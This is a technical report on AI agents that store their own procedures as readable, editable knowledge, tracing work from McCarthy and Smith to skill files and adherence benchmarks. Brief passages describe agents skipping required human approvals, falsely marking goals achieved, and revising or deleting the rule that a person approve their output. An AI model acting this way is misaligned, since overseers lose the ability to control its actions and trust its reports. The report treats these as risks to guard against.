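# AI systems that store their own procedures as knowledge they can query, diagnose and rewrite

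## Procedures an AI system can read and change

Some AI systems keep written descriptions of how they do their tasks, which other programs can search, query and edit. Such a description, called a procedure, gives the steps of a task, their order, and the conditions under which they apply. A household robot might hold a list of steps for fetching a cup, and an assistant built on a language model might hold a page of instructions for filing an expense claim. The idea dates from the late 1950s and was common in the symbolic AI of the 1970s, which represented knowledge as explicit sentences and rules. It returned with the language-model agents of 2025 and 2026, some of which revise their own instructions after a failure. All of this work raises the questions of how readable procedures help the people who oversee a system and why it is so hard for a system to revise its own procedures reliably.

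An invented example is an office agent that sends a weekly report to a partner organisation. Its procedure has four steps, each with a precondition that must be true before the step runs and a postcondition that should be true after it.

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the table | The database is reachable | The agent has a copy of this week's table |
| 2. Remove the columns "name" and "email" | The agent has the copy | Neither column is in the copy |
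| 3. Get a person's approval | The copy is in its final form | A person has approved this copy |
| 4. Send | The approval exists | The partner has the file |

### Know-how and stored procedures

The office could send the same file without storing any such description. A programmer could write a short script that queries the database, drops two columns, waits for an approval click and sends the result. Or the office could train a neural network on past examples until it produced the right actions each week. Either system would have know-how, like a cyclist's ability to ride, that only the system itself could use. The script gives an interpreter instructions to run, but it doesn't contain a statement, such as "approval comes before sending", that another program could look up and reason from. The network's skill is spread across a great many numerical weights. More training can change it, but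 nobody can simply find the entry for "email" in the weights and delete it.

A procedure stored as data is a declarative representation that programs other than the one executing it can read, reason about and change. The distinction from other procedures is not perfectly sharp, since a script is also text that a sufficiently capable program can parse. It depends on whether other parts of the system actually have access to read, reason about and change the procedure.

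The executor carries out a procedure, and may be a conventional interpreter, a robot controller or a language model. The reviser proposes changes to stored procedures, and may well be the same language model in another role. A trace is the record of what the system did in one run, for example that on Monday the agent fetched 412 rows, removed two columns, got a colleague's approval at 10:14 and sent the file.

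This report is about stored procedures with three properties. People and programs can query them, for instance to find out whether anyone looks at a file before it leaves the office. They can also revise them. Finally, the procedures are causally connected to the system's behaviour, so changing the description changes what the system does.

To query its own knowledge, a system must be able to reason about that knowledge as well as produce explanations. In *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, Schubert (2005) wanted a system's knowledge of itself to be easy to examine and interpret. He also wanted the system to be able to display that knowledge, preferably in ordinary language, and reason about it with the same methods it applies to all its other knowledge. The last condition excludes operating systems, which monitor and correct themselves without a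 self-model they could reason with. SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's program of the early 1970s, moved simulated toy blocks on request and could explain why it had moved them, but Schubert judged that it did not really understand its own explanations.

### Causal connection

Causal connection is easy to overlook, because a description can be accurate and readable without having any effect on what it describes. For example, many offices have an internal web page that explains how the weekly report works, but editing the page doesn't change the report.

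The idea comes from Brian Cantwell Smith's MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982). Smith asked what a computing process would need to reason about its own operations in a way that affected them. He gave the example of a canoeist who falls into a river, works out afterwards that he should have leaned downstream when leaving an eddy, and then paddles exactly as before. His reflection was useless because it didn't change how he paddled. It would have been equally useless if he couldn't remember what he had been doing just before he capsized. A process's description of itself therefore has to affect its behaviour, and its behaviour has to update the description. In the reporting agent, an edit to step 2 has to change next week's file, and the trace has to show what step 2 removed this week.

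Smith used an example from automated reasoning to show how easily a system's description of reasoning can fail to affect how the system reasons. Suppose someone wants a circuit-repair program to assume that the power supply works unless it has information to the contrary. A standard theorem prover does not make default assumptions like this. If it were given a sentence describing a reasoner that does, it could draw conclusions about that reasoner, but its own reasoning would not change.

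Programming languages had a similar gap. LISP and SNOBOL let a program inspect and build other programs, but in Smith's account no high-level language let a program inspect and change the process that interprets them. He built a dialect of LISP, called 3-LISP, that did. At any point, a 3-LISP program can call a special procedure that receives two descriptions of the running computation as ordinary values. The environment records what each name currently stands for, and the continuation records what remains to be done. The procedure can examine and alter both, then resume the computation with the changes. A procedure one level up can do the same to this procedure, and so on without limit. Smith therefore defined the language as an infinite tower of processes, and had to show that a finite machine could run it. He called the ability procedural reflection, and he held that a designer must build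 it into the core of a language. Any sufficiently powerful language can model itself, but the model alone does not make the underlying machine behave accordingly.

He also argued that reflection is limited because a system's self-description always depends on some theory. 3-LISP describes itself in terms of environments and continuations, but a different theory of LISP could do without environments altogether. The agent's procedure likewise divides the work into four steps. Someone who oversees the agent by reading that procedure learns about those steps, but nothing about how the database decides which table to return.

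A program can also work without containing the ideas that explain it. Smith had 3-LISP running within a few weeks, then spent the rest of the year putting into words why it was designed that way, which he estimated was about ten times as much work. Similarly, step 2 of the weekly report, "Remove the columns 'name' and 'email'", leaves out the reason, which is presumably that the file should not identify anyone.

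### From the advice taker to Doyle's program

The idea of changing a program by telling it something predates Smith's theory. In November 1958 John McCarthy proposed a system called the advice taker. McCarthy and Minsky, in an MIT progress report, described it as a system for "instructing the computer in declarative, as well as imperative, sentences". An imperative sentence gives an order, while a declarative one describes a situation and leaves the machine to work out what to do. McCarthy wanted a person to be able to improve the program's behaviour while knowing no more about its internals than one needs to know to instruct a human being. LISP began as a tool for experimenting with the advice taker, according to McCarthy's *Recursive functions of symbolic expressions and their computation by machine, Part I*. McCarthy granted that imperative sentences also have an advantage, since a machine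 carries out a procedure faster when someone has already laid it out.

That trade-off grew into a dispute in the 1970s over whether a program should hold its knowledge as statements or as procedures. According to Smith, the early general problem solvers worked from mostly declarative descriptions and proved ineffective on particular problems, so researchers began writing expertise directly into procedures. Winograd took that side, and the title of his account of SHRDLU, *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*, reflects the position. Procedural programs searched less aimlessly, but they were brittle and hard to extend beyond their built-in skills. Wilks (1974), in *Natural Language Understanding Systems Within the AI Paradigm*, compared the language programs of the day partly by how easy their procedural and static representations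 were to understand. Marvin Minsky looked for a middle way. In Murdock's (1997) summary, he argued in 1975 that the factual and procedural contents of memory needed to be much more closely connected.

Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's scripts, from the same decade, are an early example of routines written as data. Their restaurant script describes a typical meal out, in which people sit down, order, eat and pay. Given a story in which a man orders soup and leaves a tip, a program with the script can infer that he ate the soup. The program used the script to understand other people's behaviour, so changing the script would have changed how the program interpreted stories, but not the behaviour the script described. Schubert thought the work was promising but that Schank's group held it back by insisting on breaking every action into primitive elements and by lacking well-founded methods for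 uncertain inference.

Jon Doyle applied this kind of description to the program itself. In *A Model for Deliberation, Action, and Introspection* (1980), he complained that only the programmer could change programs such as SHRDLU, because they had no access to the information that controlled them. He proposed a design called SEAN, in which the program describes its own beliefs, desires, intentions, past actions and skills in a single formal language and reasons about them as it would about anything else. The program chooses among skills stored in a procedure library. Some are primitives, which simply run. Others are plans, which the program can read and which contain intentions, assumptions and provisions for special cases. Further statements record what each procedure is good for and link its preconditions to its postconditions, in the form that if P holds before the action, Q holds after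 it.

SEAN runs in a loop. It reviews its desires and intentions, selects one to work on, searches the library for a way to carry it out, and either runs a primitive or adopts the intentions a plan specifies. It records its inferences and actions as it goes. When a skill doesn't meet its specification, the program forms an intention to decide how to modify it, then deliberates about which plan is at fault and how to patch it. Doyle distinguished a skill that fails in a normal situation, which needs repair, from one that fails in a situation nobody had considered, where the set of skills has to grow to cover the new case. The program uses its stored values to choose between possible repairs.

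No complete, working version of SEAN existed when Doyle submitted the thesis. He guessed, offhand, that the record-keeping might multiply memory use by about a hundred, and similar programs he had written took 15 minutes of processor time on trivial problems. He thought the records justified the extra memory and time, because a program that discards the reasons for its steps has to search blindly later. The thesis therefore argues for a design that had been tested only in parts, and it gives no evidence that the whole would work.

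Doyle's design can also leave actions unrecorded, which makes oversight harder. The readable plans direct the program, but primitives do the bulk of the computing, and Doyle wanted the program to compile its plans into new primitives for speed. If a primitive pushes one block aside to reach another without recording it, the move is missing from the history of actions. When asked about the move later, the program has to work from its knowledge of its primitives. If that knowledge shows only that one of them could have moved the block, the program can report that it might have done so. If it also covers more about how that primitive is called, the program may be able to infer that the move must have happened, and why.

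### Why the idea came back

Doyle lacked, among other things, an encoding of any large body of facts about the world outside the program. Language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, provide a rough substitute. An agent is a program that lets a language model act through tools such as a database or a mail client. It can attempt an instruction like "remove anything that identifies a person" even though nobody has formally defined a person or identification, so its procedures can be written in ordinary prose. Many agents now keep their procedures in skill files, which are pages of instructions, often packaged with code, that the model reads when a task calls for them.

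Storing procedures as text is appealing largely for practical reasons. Putting a new lesson into a model's weights takes training, and most people who use a model through a company's servers cannot change its weights. They can edit a text file in a minute, compare it with last week's version and restore the old version if the edit turns out badly. The model can edit the file too. For example, the agent that sent the report can read its own trace, draft a new step 2 and save it without a programmer.

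The causal connection between a procedure's description and the system's behavior has become weaker. In 3-LISP, a changed description governs the next step because Smith built the language that way. A skill file is only part of the text a model reads, and the model's training also affects what it does next, so it may skip a step or do two in the wrong order. Editing the file changes what the model reads, but only later traces will show whether it changed what the agent does.

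Smith pointed out that a process made out of representations doesn't automatically have access to them. An agent that has to explain how it sends a report may read the file that stores the procedure, or it may produce a plausible explanation without opening the file.

### The week the report fails

The invented agent sends its report without trouble for months. Then someone adds a column called "contact" to the table. The agent fetches the table, removes "name" and "email", gets its approval and sends the file, but the partner rejects it.

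Every postcondition held that week. The two columns were gone, a person had approved the copy, and the partner had the file. The agent followed its procedure exactly, so comparing the trace with the procedure reveals no error. The list of columns in step 2 may have been too narrow, or the approver in step 3 may have approved the file because it looked familiar. Perhaps the procedure needed another step to detect changes in the table's structure. The partner's objection may also have had nothing to do with privacy, perhaps because its import software expects a fixed number of columns.

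The repairs differ as much as the diagnoses. The reviser could add "contact" to the list, tell the agent to remove anything that identifies a person, or have it keep only the columns the partner has agreed to receive. A careless reviser might notice that approval did not prevent the rejection and delete step 3 as a waste of time.

Building and maintaining such a system starts with writing the procedure in a form that both people and programs can use. The next step is getting the executor to follow it, since there is little point in repairing instructions that the agent ignores. People can then query the procedure, for example to find out which steps use personal data. After the rejection, diagnosis traces the failure to a step, a condition or a missing piece of knowledge, and the reviser rewrites that part. A check compares the new version with rules it must keep, such as that a person sees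 every file before it goes out. A test then runs it on old tables and on tables with unfamiliar columns to find out whether it works better and whether anything that used to work now fails. Finally, someone with the authority to replace the old version approves the new one. In this office, that person should not be the agent, because the agent can rewrite the step that requires it to ask for approval.

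## Choosing how to write the procedures down

There are many ways to write down the four steps of the weekly report. Each makes some facts easy for a program to find and leaves others out. That limits all the later work, because a reviser can't repair a precondition that nobody recorded. The older forms, from agent programming, planning and robotics, have a strict syntax, while the newer ones are mostly prose.

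### Plan rules

In 1987 Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky described the Procedural Reasoning System, the ancestor of many languages for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. A BDI agent keeps beliefs about the world, goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. Vieira, Moreira and colleagues (2011) explain in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication in an Agent-Oriented Programming Language* that planning from scratch can take too long for a system under time pressure. Programmers therefore write the plans beforehand, and the agent chooses among them as it runs.

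AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996, reduces this approach to a small logical language. Each plan has a trigger (the event that makes it relevant), a context (what the agent must believe in order to use it) and a body (the actions and subgoals to carry out in order). The weekly report might look like this:

```
@weekly_report
+!report_sent(Week)
   :  database_reachable & partner(P)
   <- fetch_table(Week, T);
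      remove_columns(T, "name", "email");
      !approved(T);
      send(T, P).
```

The first line is a label. The second is the trigger, which matches whenever the agent acquires the goal of having that week's report sent. The context follows the colon and the body follows the arrow. In the body, `!approved(T)` is a subgoal, so the agent looks for another plan that achieves approval. It finds plans by what they achieve, not by name, and can hold several for the same goal. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*, a 2012 paper on proving properties of such programs, treats a rule of this kind as the programmer's advice that the body is a reasonable way to reach the goal when the agent believes the context. Following that advice doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the goal.

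The choice of trigger affects how widely the agent can use a plan. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* points out that a plan with one triggering condition written into it can't be used under another. If the rule above began with "it is Monday morning", the agent couldn't use it when the partner asks for a copy on Thursday. It also matters when a condition has to hold. According to *Chapter 8. Plans* of the documentation for Jadex, another BDI platform, a precondition has to hold before a plan starts, while a context condition has to hold while the plan runs, and the plan fails if it stops holding. If a programmer made "the database is reachable" a context condition, an outage would stop the report even if it began after the agent had fetched the table.

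Plan rules are easy to query and edit. The documentation of Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak, lists operations that find, add and remove plans while the agent runs. One of them, described in Jason's *Class plan_label*, takes a label and returns the agent's matching plan as data. Plans also carry a record of their source, and in one of Jason's examples an agent removes specific plans that it got from another agent, Bob. Deleting a plan may not undo its effects, since the agent may still hold false beliefs it formed by using the plan. Jensen and Villadsen (2015), in *Plan-belief Revision in Jason*, implemented a way to restore consistency among beliefs when an agent gains or loses plans.

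AgentSpeak also defines exactly what it means for its agents to believe or intend something. This makes model checking possible, in which a program searches the states an agent can reach for any that break a requirement. But Meneguzzi and Luck observed that plans in these languages usually contain no information about the consequences of executing them. The rule above, for example, includes a step that removes two columns but not the postcondition that neither column remains.

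### Task networks and behaviour trees

A hierarchical task network (HTN) uses methods to break large tasks into smaller ones until it reaches steps the executor can perform directly. *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows* (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025) defines a method as a name with any parameters, the task it can break down, a possibly empty set of preconditions, and an ordered list of subtasks. The office could have one method for "get approval" that asks the manager and another that asks the deputy, whose precondition is that the manager is away. A program can find every task that involves approval at any depth, or check that each subtask is a basic step or has a method. Editing is local, because a new method for "get approval" changes nothing in the tasks that call for it. The order of the methods matters, though, since planners often take the first one that fits.

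Behaviour trees spread from video games to robotics. The leaves of a tree are conditions, which test something, and actions, which do something. The executor visits the tree repeatedly from the top, and every node it visits returns success, failure or "running". A sequence node runs its children in order and stops at the first that fails or is still running. A fallback node tries its children in order until one succeeds or is still running. Here is the weekly report as a tree, with indentation to show the branches:

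```
Sequence
  Fallback
    Condition: the agent has this week's table
    Sequence
      Condition: the database is reachable
      Action:    fetch this week's table
  Fallback
    Condition: "name" and "email" are not in the copy
    Action:    remove "name" and "email"
  Fallback
    Condition: a person has approved this copy
    Action:    ask a person to approve this copy
  Action: send the copy to the partner
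```

The tree contains the postconditions that the plan rule left out, because each fallback checks whether its result already holds before doing any work. If someone changes the copy while the agent is preparing to send it, the approval condition becomes false on the next visit and the agent asks for approval again. Every subtree returns one of the same three values, so an editor can replace one subtree without changing the rest. A program can also verify that the send action never runs unless the approval branch has succeeded.

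A tree can pass that last check and still send unapproved files. The approval branch also succeeds when the action "ask a person to approve this copy" returns success, and a careless programmer might have that action return success as soon as the request goes out. The tree doesn't describe the code that determines what each leaf means. The plan rule has the same weakness, since any plan that completes will satisfy `!approved(T)`, including one that approves everything.

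### Recording what each part is for

Task-method-knowledge (TMK) models, which Ashok Goel and his colleagues at Georgia Tech developed, add a description of purpose. A task entry records the task's inputs and outputs, what must be true before it runs and what it should make true. A method entry describes how to do the task, as a set of states with subtasks and transitions between them. The knowledge part defines the concepts and relations that the task and method entries refer to.

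In a TMK model of the weekly report, the task behind step 2 could be to ensure that no column in the copy identifies a person. The method would be to remove "name" and "email". Because the model records the goal separately from the method, a program can check whether the method still achieves the goal, which it couldn't do with only a list of columns. It would detect the problem with "contact" only if the knowledge part recorded that a contact column identifies people. Somebody has to write the model and keep it up to date, but it provides a better basis for diagnosis and repair. A system called REM used models of this kind to revise its own procedures.

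### Procedures as logical statements

A more radical option is to drop the special format and write procedures in the same language as everything else the system knows. OpenCog's AtomSpace does this with a graph, and Pei Wang's reasoner, NARS, does it with logical statements. Wang's *Behavioral Self-Programming by Reasoning* describes NARS statements of the form C ⇒ (S ⇒ R), which can record that operation S leads to R under condition C. For example, if the copy lacks names and emails, sending it leads the partner to accept it. The parts of a statement can be compound, so a collection of such statements can work as a program with sequences, conditions and repetition.

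Each statement about the world carries two numbers. Frequency is the share of the evidence so far that is positive. Confidence is the share that present evidence would make up of all the evidence after a further fixed amount, k, had come in. If w is the amount of evidence and w⁺ the positive part, then

frequency = w⁺ / w and confidence = w / (w + k).

If k = 1 and the partner has accepted four reports out of five, the frequency is 0.8 and the confidence is 5/6, or about 0.83. If the partner then accepts all of the next fifteen reports, NARS merges the evidence and both figures rise to about 0.95.

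With procedures in this form, a system can reason from a goal back to the operations that might achieve it, using the same rules it applies to any other belief. It can also form a tentative new procedure after seeing one event follow another. Confidence never reaches 1, so NARS can revise any belief, including those its designers put in, which is a drawback for an overseer. It could presumably also revise a rule that a person must approve each file, unless something outside the reasoner enforced it. Wang adds that behaviour usually comes from many beliefs together and that NARS lacks the predictability and repeatability of conventional programs, so a person could read every statement in the system and still not know what it will do.

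### Program code and skill files

Procedures can be written as code, as in Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent from 2023 that kept its skills as a library of functions written by a language model. Code has more tools for checking than any other form. A compiler finds syntax errors, a type checker finds some mismatches between parts, and tests compare results with expectations. A reviser can also make precise edits, changing one line and comparing versions. But many questions about the purpose of code have no mechanical answer, and Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, rules out a general method for deciding what arbitrary programs compute. Checking whether every path to `send()` passes through an approval is feasible in a short script but may be very hard in a large program.

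Skill files are much looser. Anthropic published the SKILL.md format in 2025. A skill is a folder that contains a file called SKILL.md and, if the author wants, scripts and other resources. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, describes three layers. The first is a short description that helps the agent decide whether the skill is relevant, the second is the instructions, and the third holds any code, data schemas or further skills. The agent reads them in that order and only as far as it needs to, which keeps the amount of text in front of the model small. The weekly report as a skill file might be:

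```
---
name: weekly-report
description: Prepare and send the weekly table to our partner.
---
1. Run scripts/fetch.py to get this week's table.
2. Remove "name" and "email". The file must not identify
   anyone, so if there is a column you haven't seen before,
   stop and ask about it.
3. Show the final copy to a colleague and wait for approval.
   If the copy changes afterwards, ask again.
4. Send the approved copy to the partner.
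```

Anyone in the office could have written this, and it covers the situation that the agent mishandled. If the agent finds an unfamiliar column called "contact", it should now ask about it. The file also includes the reason for step 2, which helps a reader judge cases that the author didn't foresee.

| Fact | Plan rule | Behaviour tree | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to start | Trigger | Outside the tree | Description, in prose |
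| Approval comes before sending | Order of the body | Order of the branches | Numbered steps, in prose |
| What should hold after step 2 | Absent | Condition | Prose |
| Why the columns have to go | Absent | Absent | Prose |
| What to do about a new column | Absent | Absent | Prose |

The skill file has an entry in every row, but a program with fixed rules can do little with any of them. It can check that the header is well formed, confirm that `scripts/fetch.py` exists and find the word "approval", but it can't settle whether changing the file's name counts as changing the copy, or whether a colleague's "looks fine so far" is an approval. A language model can answer such questions, though it may be wrong and may answer differently the next time. Queries on the strict forms return the same answer every time, but they cover only the facts someone chose to encode.

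Strict forms also make some errors easier to detect. An interpreter can report that a plan rule refers to an action that doesn't exist, but a skill file that refers to a renamed database column is still valid English, so the error can go unnoticed. This is one reason designers who start with skill files tend to add structure to them, sometimes by compiling them into programs.

### Six meanings of "skill"

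Researchers use the word "skill" for much more than skill files. Li surveyed 124 papers, up to the end of May 2026, on collections of skills that change over time. All but 21 date from 2026. He found six structurally different things called "skills" and compared them by whether people can inspect, edit and verify them.

| Sense of "skill" | Readable | Editable without retraining | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
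| Executable code | Yes | Yes | Tests, trial runs, validators |
| Short lesson in ordinary language | Yes | Yes | Indirect, through later success |
| SKILL.md package | Yes | Yes | Tests of attached code, judges, results on held-out tasks |
| Change to a model's weights | No | No, with one partial exception | Probes of behaviour |
| Record of past runs | Yes | Partly | Indirect |
| Label for a capability | Yes | Partly | None |

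Five of the six forms are readable, but only executable code routinely comes with direct tests. Anyone can read a label such as "privacy specialist", but it contains nothing to test. An overseer who hears that an agent has "inspectable skills" still needs to ask how those skills are written down.

Li compares what each form permits, not how well anyone inspects or verifies in practice. He also distinguishes tools from skills, more by their history than by their format. A Python function is a tool if somebody supplies it to the agent ready-made, and a skill if the agent proposes, revises and maintains it. He therefore proposes that a skill's record should contain more than instructions. It should also cover when the skill applies, when it stops, how other programs call it, how to edit and verify it, and which earlier version it replaced. Of these additions, the skill file above covers when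 the skill applies and barely touches the rest.

### Putting structure around a language model

Several recent designs combine a strict form with prose. The simplest keeps the hierarchy of a task network but describes its contents in English. Hsiao and colleagues built one such system, ProcLLM, at the US Naval Research Laboratory. A conventional program tracks the task list and gives the language model one small task at a time. When the model reports that it has finished, a second model call checks whether the result meets a condition such as "notes contain a flight number and cost". The methods have no formal preconditions, so a program can check the order of the subtasks but needs a model to judge whether each is complete.

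The argument for splitting up tasks is a simple inequality. If P(κⱼ) is the probability of completing subtask j, splitting helps when

P(full task) < P(κ₁) × P(κ₂) × … × P(κₙ).

If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each of four subtasks, it has about a 66% chance of completing all four, so splitting the task helps only if the agent would complete the whole task less often than that. Hsiao and colleagues expected splitting to help because a model given one small task has less irrelevant text in its context.

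In a test on 43 simplified travel bookings, an agent had to choose an outbound flight, a return flight and a hotel. Without a task network, GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, never chose the first flight correctly. With a network written by people, it chose the first flight correctly in 81% of cases, both flights in 60%, and both flights and the hotel in 40%. In a puzzle about stacking blocks, a 20-billion-parameter model with a network beat the 120-billion-parameter model without one.

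Part of the gain over zero came from stopping one model from rereading files. Hsiao and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120b, without a network, would read the same two files over and over until it ran out of turns. In some of their tests, adding a phrase about note-taking to the goal could reduce the problem, so a fairer comparison would have given the baseline that phrase too.

A goal graph records how goals depend on each other, but not the methods for achieving them. In *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026), each node is a goal with preconditions and postconditions, and the links show which goals are prerequisites for others. For example, making a diamond axe in Minecraft requires diamonds and sticks, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and so on down to basic actions. Goals that don't depend on each other can be completed in either order. A program can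 check that the graph has no cycles and that every basic goal is reachable, and after a failure it can look up which prerequisite was missing.

The evidence comes from 66 Minecraft tasks with 30 runs each. On the hardest tier, an agent using the graph with the model Llama 3.2-Vision succeeded 66% of the time, while every alternative scored zero. With Gemma 3, it succeeded 32% of the time, and the alternatives reached at most 11.5%. Minecraft suits this form unusually well, because most of the difficulty lies in prerequisites and players have documented nearly all of them. Leung and colleagues present their examples from medicine, software and manufacturing only as illustrations.

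Their graphs can't express loops, which rules out steps such as "revise the copy until the colleague approves it". They also warn that a language model may mark a goal as achieved when it isn't, leaving a record of the run that looks orderly but is wrong. For important goals, they recommend evidence from the environment over the model's own report.

A typed contract declares what kinds of input and output a skill has and what must hold before and after it runs. ContractSkill, one of the systems in Li's survey, turns loosely written web skills into contracts with preconditions and postconditions. A program can check these contracts, and a reviser can patch them one part at a time. For the weekly report, a contract might require the output to have exactly the columns in the partner's agreement. That condition would have caught "contact" without any judgement about privacy. But a contract covers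 only the properties someone thought to declare, and Li notes that passing one doesn't show that a skill will work elsewhere.

Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *Phronix*, offer a rule for dividing a procedure between code and prose. Anything with one right answer for given inputs belongs in code, and prose should carry only the decisions that need judgement. They developed the rule on a scientific computing task in which an agent had to install a tracing program and mark the parts of an application to trace. The installation needed the same extra compiler flag every time on that machine, so it became code. The choice of which functions to mark stayed in a skill file. When Phronix plans how to solve a new class of problem, it rejects any step that isn't tagged for either code or prose.

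Phronix also makes the prose easier to query by splitting skill files into blocks with permanent labels and retrieving only the relevant ones. Structural checks confirm that headers parse, links point to something that exists and code compiles. Phronix also looks for duplicates by comparing pieces of code after removing comments and function names. None of these checks can show that the advice in a block is right.

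Devarajan and colleagues tested Phronix on 30 software-repair tasks with three models. Without it, the models solved 29%, 27% and 65% of the tasks. With Phronix starting from an empty store, they solved 67%, 74% and 88%, and with the store from those runs, they solved 91%, 87% and 89%. The last figures are for the same 30 tasks, so they show that the system can repeat work it has already done, not that the lessons transfer to new problems. The baseline also got one measured attempt per task, while Phronix could make up to five. The rule about code and prose is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the tests did not isolate it from the rest of the system.

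### Who writes all this?

The long-standing objection to explicit procedures is that people have to write them. Developers of expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Getting knowledge out of experts, formalising it and maintaining it was expensive, and the resulting systems failed when situations differed from what the experts had described. According to Leung and colleagues, this was among the main reasons expert systems failed to scale. Li finds the same complaint in papers on skill files, which describe the writing as labour-intensive, and adds that an office has to invest in each skill before it knows which ones will be useful.

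Programs have long been able to write some procedures. Meneguzzi and Luck gave an AgentSpeak interpreter a planner that adds new plans to the library, and *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) derives plans from a logical model. Both need a formal description of the domain, which someone still has to write.

Language models can work from ordinary documents instead. A model built the entire Minecraft graph from 514 wiki pages and 859 recipe files. Hsiao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a problem description, the agent's instructions and two sample entries, and asked it for a task network. On the block-stacking puzzle and a second planning problem, using the generated networks worked better than using none. Results were mixed when compared with human-written networks, which tended to be more specific.

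Having a model draft the procedures saves work in writing them, but someone still has to check the drafts. Leung and colleagues point out that it is circular to have a model that makes ordering errors write the structure meant to prevent them. They recommend treating a drafted graph as a hypothesis, and they consider expert human review the strongest safeguard available for high-stakes work. However, review is now much slower than drafting. With one of the three models, Phronix produced 924 skills and tools in a single run of 30 tasks, which would take a reviewer 77 hours to check at five minutes each.

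Easy drafting also does little about brittleness. A model that drafts the weekly procedure from the office manual will include "name" and "email" if the manual mentions them, and will probably miss "contact" if it doesn't. The model can redraft the procedure within seconds of the partner's complaint, which the experts of the 1980s could not do. But someone or something still has to find out what went wrong and tell a good redraft from a bad one.

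## Making the system do what its procedures say

Suppose the office's skill file requires a colleague's approval before the report goes out, but the agent sometimes sends it without asking. Anyone who reads the file will wrongly believe that a colleague checks every report. A reviser that adds "contact" to step 2 may see no change the following week. Diagnosis also gets harder, since a bad result could come from a wrong instruction or from a correct one the agent skipped. Designers therefore need to know that the agent follows its procedures before querying or revising them.

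There is rarely any doubt that a conventional interpreter will follow its procedures. An AgentSpeak interpreter, for example, takes its actions only from its plans, although an action can fail or the programmer may have written the wrong one. When a language-model agent opens a skill file, the surrounding software copies the file into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before producing its next output. An instruction in the file to get approval makes the agent more likely to ask, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

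Skill files can also have unintended effects. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) notes that a skill's wording about folders and modules can influence where an agent saves its work. In *The Regression Tax*, Tank and Nama (2026) compared agents with and without skills in nearly 6,000 runs on office tasks. They found that a skill in an agent's context could change its behaviour even if the agent never invoked the skill. Some skills also led agents to skip checks they would otherwise have made on their own output.

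*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing an agent's notes changes how well it performs. The four systems studied store their experience as full traces of earlier runs, short lessons distilled from those runs, or both. Removing the traces or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually lowered success rates sharply, while doing the same to the lessons often made almost no difference. In one system that stored only lessons, deleting them lowered success on all four kinds of web task, but replacing them with meaningless characters had a negligible effect, so apparently a block of advice helped whatever it contained.

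Models had written these lessons themselves, and many were vague, so a precise skill file may well have more influence. An agent's behaviour can also change without affecting its success rate. Still, the results suggest that readable notes can improve an agent's performance even when the agent isn't following their content.

### Measuring adherence

Adherence is the share of a procedure's applicable requirements that a run satisfies. Measuring it requires a list of those requirements, a trace of the run, and a verifier that compares the two. Task success is a poor substitute because an agent can produce an acceptable report while skipping a required approval.

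Success rates can even mislead about whether a skill helped. In *Skill Following*, Cho and Park (2026) gave 17 models a small library of skills to search. In one set of 80 programming tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 6.2 percentage points more accurate on tasks where it retrieved a skill than on the others. But compared with runs without the library, access to the skills lowered accuracy on those same tasks by 15.6 points. The skills had seemed to help because the model retrieved them on easier tasks.

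Measures of adherence are based on what happened during a run. The scoring guide in *SkillCoach* (2026) separately scores whether the agent chose the right skill, performed its key steps, did them in the right order and visibly checked the result. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) distinguishes writing good updates from benefiting from them, and also scores adherence at five points in a run.

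Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, tested eight models on 177 tasks using 79 published skills. The agent has to open a skill's file to read more than its name and short description. The score for a run is

SU = g × (0.7C + 0.3B),

where g is 1 if the agent opened the skill and 0 if it didn't, C is the weighted share of required actions it performed, and B is the weighted share of prohibitions it respected. If the reporting agent opened its file, met three of five equally weighted requirements and broke no prohibitions, it would score 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. If it never opened the file, it would score zero even if the report turned out perfectly.

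Han and colleagues removed any requirement that a strong model met without seeing the skill. This isolates the skill's contribution, but it makes the scores lower than overall adherence because the easy requirements don't count. They ran each model in two harnesses (programs that manage a model's context and tools), Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Here are the results for four of the models, with the Claude Code figure first.

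| Model | Opened the skill | Compliance (C) after opening it | Overall score (SU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97% / 97% | 0.625 / 0.490 | 0.613 / 0.503 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% / 88% | 0.638 / 0.626 | 0.597 / 0.559 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32% / 65% | 0.588 / 0.571 | 0.250 / 0.379 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 45% / 68% | 0.590 / 0.304 | 0.318 / 0.238 |

The highest overall score in the test was 0.613. Some agents mostly failed to open the skill, but even those that opened it nearly every time performed only about half to two-thirds of the required actions. The harness also made a large difference, so an office that changes either its model or its harness would need to measure adherence again.

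Putting the whole skill in the context from the start mainly helped agents recognise that it was relevant, and did little to improve how well they followed it. Adding nine unrelated skills to the library made agents less likely to open the right one, usually because they opened none. Agents were generally better at respecting prohibitions than at completing required steps. The exception was security skills, where they often carried out the safety steps and then did something the skill prohibited.

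Following a skill only partly can be worse than working without it. Han and colleagues paired 779 runs in which an agent opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. The skill raised task completion when SU was above roughly 0.5 and lowered it below that. They suggest that an agent following half a procedure commits to a prescribed tool or format and then doesn't finish the job. But the study didn't randomly assign how closely agents followed the skills, so differences between tasks may explain some of the pattern.

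### Clauses that depend on each other

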